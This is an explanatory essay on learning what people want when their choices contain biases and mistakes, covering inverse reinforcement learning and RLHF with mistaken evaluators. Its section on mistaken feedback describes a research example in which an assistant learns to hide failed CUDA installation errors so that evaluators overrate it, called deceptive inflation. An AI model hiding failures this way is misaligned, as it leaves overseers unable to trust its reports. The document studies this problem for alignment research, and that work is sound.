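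Shah and colleagues thought that learning a person's biases helped much less than using a neural network hurt, because the network plans only approximately. For an optimal person, an exact planner that assumed optimal behaviour scored 98 percent, and the network that learned from known rewards scored 87 percent. Their full results are more favourable to learning. The exact planner did better for all six people who chose without noise, but worse for five of the six who chose noisily, and for two of those it scored only 9 percent.

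Grids with known rewards serve the same purpose as the answer key in subtraction, but someone has to specify the rewards. Shah and colleagues knew them because they had written the simulation. With real people, a researcher would have to decide what each person wanted in the training tasks, which is a normative assumption. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, point out that asking people doesn't avoid the problem, because biases can affect their answers too. Researchers with a wrong theory of those biases "would remain deluded about the subjects' true preferences".

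The method also assumes that people plan the same way in both sets of tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different tasks. For example, someone who plans well in chess may still plan badly for retirement.

More recent work keeps the approach and its assumptions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also learns how people behave from examples with known rewards, and concludes that methods using behaviour alone "inevitably rely on strong assumptions" about how rewards lead to behaviour. Economists have studied the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that neither can uniquely recover preferences and beliefs without strong prior assumptions. In their example of tennis serves, a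 known reward helps to identify beliefs. We can reasonably assume that a server wants to win the point, but few decisions outside sport have such an obvious aim.

### Why people agree about irrationality

People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes, but this doesn't show that behaviour alone can separate the two. If someone searches the house for glasses that are on their own head, observers assume that the person wants the glasses and doesn't know where they are, not that the person enjoys searching.

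Armstrong and Mindermann conclude instead that, because their theorem applies to human observers too, people who agree must share normative assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour alone. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) suggests a possible source for these assumptions by treating rationality as a social norm that people learn from those around them. This would explain why people agree within a culture and sometimes disagree across cultures. The paper also questions whether people have a fixed reward function to infer, since someone may prefer rock music at one time and electronic music at another.

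An AI system could learn the norm too, from which actions people call foolish, but calling an action foolish is also behaviour, so the theorem covers it. The system would have to assume that people are good judges of foolishness and say what they think. That assumption is more modest than perfect rationality and probably better, but what people say and do cannot prove it.

### What a partly wrong assumption costs

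The rough assumption that people choose sensibly is sometimes good enough. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips on Google Maps and used them to improve the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. The assumption does little harm there because most travellers want to reach their destination without much trouble. It would do more harm with someone who smokes every day and wishes they could stop.

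*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses this smoker to explain why it models particular biases, including hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward *d* days away is worth 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value. With *k* = 1, a person values $110 in 31 days at 3.44 and $100 in 30 days at 3.23, so they plan to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, they value the $100 at 100 and the $110 at only 55, so they take the $100.

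Two models, one that allowed for temptation and one that did not, inferred the preferences of someone who ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. On the way to the café, the person took a long detour to avoid passing the doughnut shop. The model without temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts and had to treat the detour as noise. The model with temptation gave a 59 percent probability that the person preferred the café, since someone who wanted doughnuts would have had no reason to avoid the shop.

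Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 percent thought the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues took this as support for their model. The result also suggests that people agree less about irrationality than the glasses example implies, since almost half of the participants gave the other answer.

Assuming a person has the wrong bias can be as misleading as assuming they have none. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A system that accounted for temptation but not for underestimation might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

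Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which wrong assumptions about how people choose are safe. If a system assumes that people are optimal and they are not, it has no guarantee of finding the right goals. Assuming noisy rationality is safer, because the system still learns which policies are best for the person as long as the person takes the best actions more often than any others. To learn how the person would rank all policies, including bad ones, the system can be wrong only about β, which measures how reliably people choose well.

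With either model, a system that is wrong about γ, the weight on later rewards, can infer the wrong reward function. Suppose a system assumes that γ is 0.99. It can't distinguish a reward function *R* from *R* + 0.99Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*), where Φ is a potential, so it may return the second. If the person's γ is really 0.98, the harmless change would have been 0.98Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*), and the system has added an extra 0.01Φ(*s*′). When Φ is 1,000 for some place, the system wrongly adds a reward of 10 every time the person goes there.

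Even a small mistake about γ can cause a large error in the inferred reward function, because a larger Φ can make up for the mistake's small size. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1. However small the mistake about γ, no standard model can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true reward functions, and at 0.5 the two are nearly unrelated. The same is true of small mistakes about what each action leads to. A person with a false belief plans with this kind of mistake, so a system that assumes the person knows the facts has no such guarantee either.

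These results are about what can be guaranteed, and the typical error may be much smaller. A system that excluded potentials as large as 1,000 would avoid the worst cases. But this would require knowing that the person's real reward function was among those that remained, just as a diagnostician needs the child's bug to be in the library.

### When mistakes reveal more than good choices

Irrational behaviour can also make goals easier to infer, if the observer knows the kind of irrationality. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers merging into a lane. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whether they cared a lot about speed or only a little. Among drivers who planned three or five steps ahead, those who cared most about speed tried to overtake by going off the road, and the others merged.

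With four possible reward functions, an observer starts with two bits of uncertainty. Chan and colleagues' figures imply that watching a driver who plans three steps ahead removes about one bit, while watching one who plans five steps ahead removes about 0.8 bits, and one who plans seven steps ahead less than 0.01. The worse drivers, who planned fewer steps ahead, were more informative because their actions depended more on what they wanted.

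Noise can help in a similar way. A perfectly rational person who prefers coffee to tea always chooses coffee, which reveals nothing about how strong the preference is. A noisily rational person chooses coffee more often the stronger the preference, so an observer who knows β can work out its strength after seeing enough choices.

Chan and colleagues tested eight kinds of irrationality in small random environments. Seven of them, at some level of the bias, made rewards easier to infer than perfect rationality did. The exception was a model of how people weigh gains and losses. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because they told the observer which planner each simulated person had.

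When the observer instead assumed noisy rationality, its inferences were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. For example, a person who looks only a few steps ahead may go to a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a larger one further away. An observer who assumes they saw both will conclude that the distant one can't be worth much more. Knowing the type of bias often made the inferences much better, even when the observer had its strength wrong. This is useful because psychologists are more likely to know that someone is short-sighted than exactly how many steps ahead they look.

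People also change as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies agents whose average loss, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero with experience. In general, an observer can recover only which action such an agent prefers in each situation, not how it ranks the others. Better guarantees are possible if the agent is noisily rational while it learns, meaning that it chooses each action with a probability based on the action's value. But to choose with exactly those probabilities, the agent would already have to know the value of every action.

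## Learning from human evaluators who are mistaken

AI developers already infer what people want from judgements that may be mistaken. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two outputs from an AI system. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. But evaluators can only judge what they think happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and gave it positive feedback.

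Suppose an evaluator sees a task end without an error message and rates the result 0.9. The rating makes sense if they value success at 1 and failure at 0, and think success is 90 percent likely. It makes equal sense if they are certain of success but value it at only 0.9.

Suppose the first explanation is right, but only half of the tasks that end silently have succeeded. A silent ending is then worth 0.5 on average, so a learner that treats the evaluator's rating of 0.9 as the true value overrates it by 0.4. A learner that has access to the evaluator's beliefs can correct for this. It divides the rating by the believed chance of success, also 0.9, to find that success is worth 1, then multiplies by the real chance to get 0.5.

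An evaluator's ratings of tasks with obvious outcomes could reveal what they believe when the outcome is unclear. If they give 1 to a visible success, 0 to a visible failure, and 0.9 to a task that ends silently, the 0.9 implies that they thought the silent task was 90 percent likely to have succeeded. This assumes that they don't care about the silence itself.

### What mistaken feedback rewards

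Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, extend this reasoning to whole sequences of events. Let *G*(*s*) be the true return of a sequence *s*, meaning the total reward it brings. The evaluator sees only an observation *o*, such as a log file, and gives each sequence a probability *B*(*s* | *o*). The judged return is the average over what the evaluator believes may have happened:

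*J*(*o*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *o*) × *G*(*s*)

The evaluator is noisily rational about judged returns, so developers can infer those returns up to a constant from enough comparisons. If they treat the judged returns as true returns, they train the system to look good to the evaluator.

In one of the paper's examples, an assistant installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips. It can also hide error messages. If the log shows only the drivers, the evaluator thinks the assistant is equally likely to have stopped there or to have hidden a failed CUDA installation.

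| After installing the drivers | True return | Log | Judged return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | Drivers only | −2 |
| Installs CUDA | 11 | Drivers and CUDA | 11 |
| Fails and shows the error | −4 | Drivers and an error | −4 |
| Fails and hides the error | −5 | Drivers only | −2 |

Suppose CUDA installs correctly half the time. Trying to install it is then worth 3.5 on average with errors visible and 3 with errors hidden. But to the evaluator, hiding errors seems to be worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, so training favours hiding them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where the system looks better by making people overestimate it more.

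A more suspicious evaluator can cause the opposite problem. Suppose CUDA installs correctly only 10 percent of the time, and the evaluator is 90 percent sure that the assistant has hidden a failure when the log mentions only the drivers. The assistant should stop after the drivers, which gives a return of 1, but the evaluator would estimate that return at −4.4. The evaluator therefore prefers that the assistant openly try to install CUDA, even though the return is only −2.5. The assistant learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to avoid looking dishonest. This is overjustification, in which a system accepts a lower return so that people underestimate it less.

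Lang and colleagues prove that if each course of events always produces the same observation, a system that looks best without being best must lead to more overestimation than the truly best system, less underestimation, or both. The judged return minus the true return equals overestimation minus underestimation. The best-looking system has a higher judged return and a lower true return than the truly best one, so this difference must be larger for the best-looking system.

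### When knowing the evaluator's beliefs is enough

A learner that knows *B* can look for returns that would explain the evaluator's choices. The true return is identifiable, up to a constant, if no other possible return function gives the same judged returns.

This condition fails in the CUDA example. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was hiding errors. If the evaluator considers both cases equally likely, their feedback reveals only the average of the two returns. Both returns are actually 11, but the feedback would be the same if success were worth 21 with errors hidden and 1 with errors visible. A learner that chose those values would still train the assistant to hide errors, even with a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs.

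Lang and colleagues tested belief-aware learning on simulated evaluators in four cases where ordinary training failed. It found the best behaviour in three of them and failed in the fourth because of this kind of ambiguity. One of the three successful cases was also ambiguous, and the researchers attributed that success to luck.

In practice, nobody knows an evaluator's beliefs exactly. The paper proves that if the true return is identifiable, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a limited error in the inferred return. The results for mistakes about γ, the weight on later rewards, are less encouraging, because even a tiny mistake could lead to a very different reward function.

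But the limit can be large when the evaluator's beliefs give little information. Suppose the learner knows that failure is worth 0 and has to infer the value of success, which is really 1. An evaluator who is 90 percent sure of success gives a rating of 0.9. If the learner thinks the evaluator is 95 percent sure, it infers that success is worth 0.95. An evaluator who is only 10 percent sure gives a rating of 0.1, and a learner that makes the same five-point mistake, thinking the evaluator is 15 percent sure, infers 0.67.

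### Modelling beliefs as features

Lang and Forré assume that evaluators think in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code works or has a security flaw, because people don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events. The true return adds up the value of each feature, weighted by how strongly the feature is present. The judged return does the same with the features the evaluator believes are present.

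Here is a simplified version of their coding example, with invented values of 1 for code that works and −2 for a security flaw:

| Program | Has a flaw | Evaluator sees a flaw | Rating | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, works | No | No | 1 | 1 |
| B, works | Yes | No | 1 | −1 |
| C, works | Yes | Yes | −1 | −1 |

A learner can't infer the value of a flaw from A and B alone, because the evaluator thought neither program had one. The ratings would even fit an evaluator who likes flaws. But the difference between the ratings of C and A shows that a flaw is worth −2, so the learner can correct the rating of B. The evaluator has to notice some flaws, though not all, and the learner has to know which ones they missed.

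A belief model is complete if it leaves no ambiguity in the return. One sufficient condition is that the features of everything that could happen are combinations of the features the evaluator believes they have seen.

Lang and Forré then ask what a learner can do without the true belief model. They say that one model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of true returns and feedback that the other allows. For example, suppose the evaluator dislikes sloppy code, while the learner's model has separate features for untidy names and missing comments. The learner's model can still cover the true one if sloppiness is a weighted sum of those two features, both in the code and in the evaluator's beliefs about it. Lang and Forré prove that if a covering model is also complete, any feature values that explain the feedback give the correct return.

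A broader model is more likely to cover the true one, but it leaves at least as much ambiguity, so it may need more varied feedback. Programs that built subtraction bugs from elementary steps had a similar trade-off. The theorem also requires the model to cover the true one exactly. Lang and Forré leave models that almost do so to future work, so the earlier paper's bound is the closest result for approximate beliefs.

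They suggest using a large language model's internal representations as the features. To imitate the evaluator's beliefs, developers could tell the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use a version of the model from partway through training. They did not test this, and they call the imitation step the most speculative part. A model told to think like an evaluator may write what an evaluator would write while its internal representations still encode a flaw that the evaluator would miss.

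### Giving evaluators better information

Developers can also try to correct the evaluators' beliefs before collecting feedback. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, studied beliefs about what a system can do. For example, a car that drives perfectly should take a fast route along a cliff, but one that sometimes swerves should take a longer route inland. An evaluator who overestimates the car that swerves may teach it to take the cliff route.

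The researchers randomly assigned people to watch a video of a simulated car driving well, a video of it crashing, or no video. Everyone then saw pairs of clips, one of faster driving and one of more cautious driving, and chose between them. After excluding people who failed attention checks and balancing the groups, the researchers compared 46 people in each group. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (*p* = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence.

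Evaluators with more accurate beliefs don't always train agents better. In a simulated grid with cliffs, the researchers varied how often the agent moved at random and how often the evaluator thought it did. When the agent moved at random half the time, evaluators who knew this produced an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for those who thought it never did. But when the agent moved at random 10 percent of the time, evaluators who wrongly thought it never did produced 3.11, compared with 1.47 for those with the correct belief.

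Evaluators may also be wrong about what will happen later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained two versions of a shopping assistant. One learned from ratings given right after each conversation, and the other from ratings given after the evaluator had seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the television the customer bought had the resolution they needed. Language models played the customers and evaluators during training. Then 200 people tried the assistants in ten shopping scenarios:

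| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility was −1 if the person bought a product that lacked a required feature, 0 if they bought nothing, and 1 if they bought the cheapest suitable product. People's first ratings of the two assistants were almost the same, although one assistant left them much worse off.

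This method lets people revise their own judgement, so the developer does not have to decide how mistaken they were. But Liang and colleagues knew when a purchase was a mistake because they had told participants what to look for, such as a television with 8K resolution. A real customer might buy a television without that feature because they had changed their mind.

### Requests that rest on a false belief

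AI assistants also have to handle instructions based on mistaken beliefs. In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a programmer who sees a missing-package error and asks an assistant to reinstall the package. The package is installed, but the program is running in a different software environment. Reinstalling the package would follow the instruction but not fix the error.

In an analysis of real conversations with coding agents, about 47 percent of instructions were judged incomplete or incorrect for the underlying task. Agents recognised the problem and adapted what they did in only 19.1 percent of those cases. Mostly they followed the instruction literally or just asked for clarification, so they did not necessarily miss every other problem.

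The researchers then built 390 test cases in which a request was based on a false belief. They asked models either to just help the user, or to first infer the user's beliefs and background and use them in the solution. The table gives average solution scores across four areas: personal preferences, culture, software and education.

| Model | Asked to help | Asked to infer beliefs first | Same, with ten turns of earlier conversation |
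|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |

Thinking about the user's beliefs seems to help more than just thinking for longer. GPT-5.6-Sol scored only 26.0 when told to reason step by step without mentioning the user's beliefs. Still, the conversations helped all four models more than the instruction to infer beliefs did, probably because a single request is often consistent with several beliefs.

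These results may not carry over fully to real users, because a language model invented the false beliefs and the conversations were simulated. The main grader, Qwen3.8-27B, was also one of the models tested, although its solution grades agreed with those of human experts on 83 percent of a sample.

Some false beliefs are easy to check against public facts. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) tests models with requests such as one to discuss the controversy over OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2019, four years before the actual release. As the title suggests, a model may know that a claim is false and still not correct it when it appears in a routine request. The hard part in these cases is using what the model already knows, not working out what the user believes.

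### Asking before acting

An assistant that isn't sure what someone wants should ask when the expected benefit of the answer exceeds the harm of interrupting. Suppose an assistant is 80 percent sure which of two things a user wants, doing the wrong one loses 10 points, and asking a question loses 1. Acting on the best guess has an expected loss of 2 points, so the assistant should ask. At 95 percent confidence, the expected loss is only 0.5, so it should act without asking. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) starts from this way of valuing questions, but adds that a question may be useful because its answer makes a better second question possible.

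To test this ability, researchers usually remove information from a complete request. *AM-Bench* (2026) compares each full task with versions in which the goal, the context or a constraint is ambiguous or missing. Researchers can then check whether an agent did what the full task specified. However, this method tests only how an agent handles missing information, not false beliefs.

*CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent that asked a question before answering 85.6 percent of vague instructions. The agent judged correctly whether to ask for 83.95 percent of all instructions, vague and clear. This combined figure is lower, which implies the agent asked unnecessary questions about more than 16 percent of the clear instructions.

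The choice of question also matters. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which measures how well assistants support people's control over their own affairs, takes away 4 of 10 points if a model's questions miss the most important unknown. Even a relevant question can fail when the person answering has a false belief. If the assistant asks the programmer, "Do you want me to reinstall the package?", the programmer will say yes. Asking what the programmer is trying to get working would reveal more.

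Under a sensible rule in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the clarifying model may ask one short question about what the user intends, but not about anything the agent could look up with its tools. In the programmer's case, the assistant would check whether the package was installed.

An assistant can also state its assumption and continue. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) distinguishes research agents that do this from those that ask and those that show no sign of noticing missing information. Stating an assumption doesn't make the user wait, but they can correct it only if they notice it in what may be a long answer.

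### When correcting people overrides them

A system that corrects people's supposed mistakes may override what they want. The programmer might know that the package is installed and want a fresh copy because the old one is damaged. The evaluator who rated a silent ending 0.9 may like quiet software. In that case, a learner that lowered the rating to 0.5 would be discarding a real preference because it wrongly assumed the evaluator was mistaken. Since behaviour alone cannot distinguish goals from mistakes, more ratings of the same kind might never reveal the learner's error.

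There is some evidence that correcting badly for a person's beliefs does harm. When Ruan and colleagues gave models beliefs and backgrounds taken from other users, average solution scores fell for every model they tested. Even without this swap, telling Claude-Sonnet-5 to infer the user's beliefs lowered its score on personal preferences from 31.9 to 27.5. Lang and colleagues also construct a case where, even with a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs, some returns that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than taking the feedback at face value.

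One reply is that the system should ask people, or show them the facts and let them judge again. This leaves the decision with them, but whoever chooses the facts can still influence it. For instance, a developer could show evaluators only a car's best drives. Dandekar and colleagues therefore recommend showing a representative sample of what the system currently does. They argue that any other selection would undermine the evaluators' autonomy and make their feedback less reliable.

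Another reply is that the system should do as it is told. This works well for a single request that is easy to undo. If the assistant reinstalls the package and the error remains, the programmer has lost a minute and learned that reinstalling doesn't fix it. Deferring to feedback during training is riskier, because training reinforces behaviour that the evaluator rates highly, which can include behaviour that exploits their mistakes. In the CUDA example, the assistant learned to hide errors because its training took the evaluator's judgement at face value.

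A more cautious approach is to act only where the competing explanations agree. Return to the silent endings, half of which are really failures, and suppose that the learner is considering three explanations of the 0.9 rating. The value of a visible success in the last row is invented:

| Explanation of the rating | True value of a silent ending | Value of a visible success |
|---|---|---|
| Success is worth 1, and the evaluator thought it 90% likely | 0.5 | 1 |
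| Success is worth 0.9, and the evaluator was certain of it | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| The evaluator likes quiet software, whether or not it worked | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The first two explanations differ on what the evaluator believes and values, but under both, the system should report its successes. If these two were the only possibilities, the learner would not need to know which was right. Under the third, the system should not report them, so the learner should ask whether the evaluator minds extra messages.

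Lang and colleagues suggest research on learning methods that act conservatively in this way when several returns fit the feedback. These methods would still need assumptions about which explanations to take seriously. If they allowed for people who want the exact opposite of what they seem to want, no action would ever be best under every explanation. Even if they considered only reasonable explanations, there might be no action that works well under all of them. For example, an assistant that manages the account of the person who never pays into a pension has to either save or spend until that person answers.
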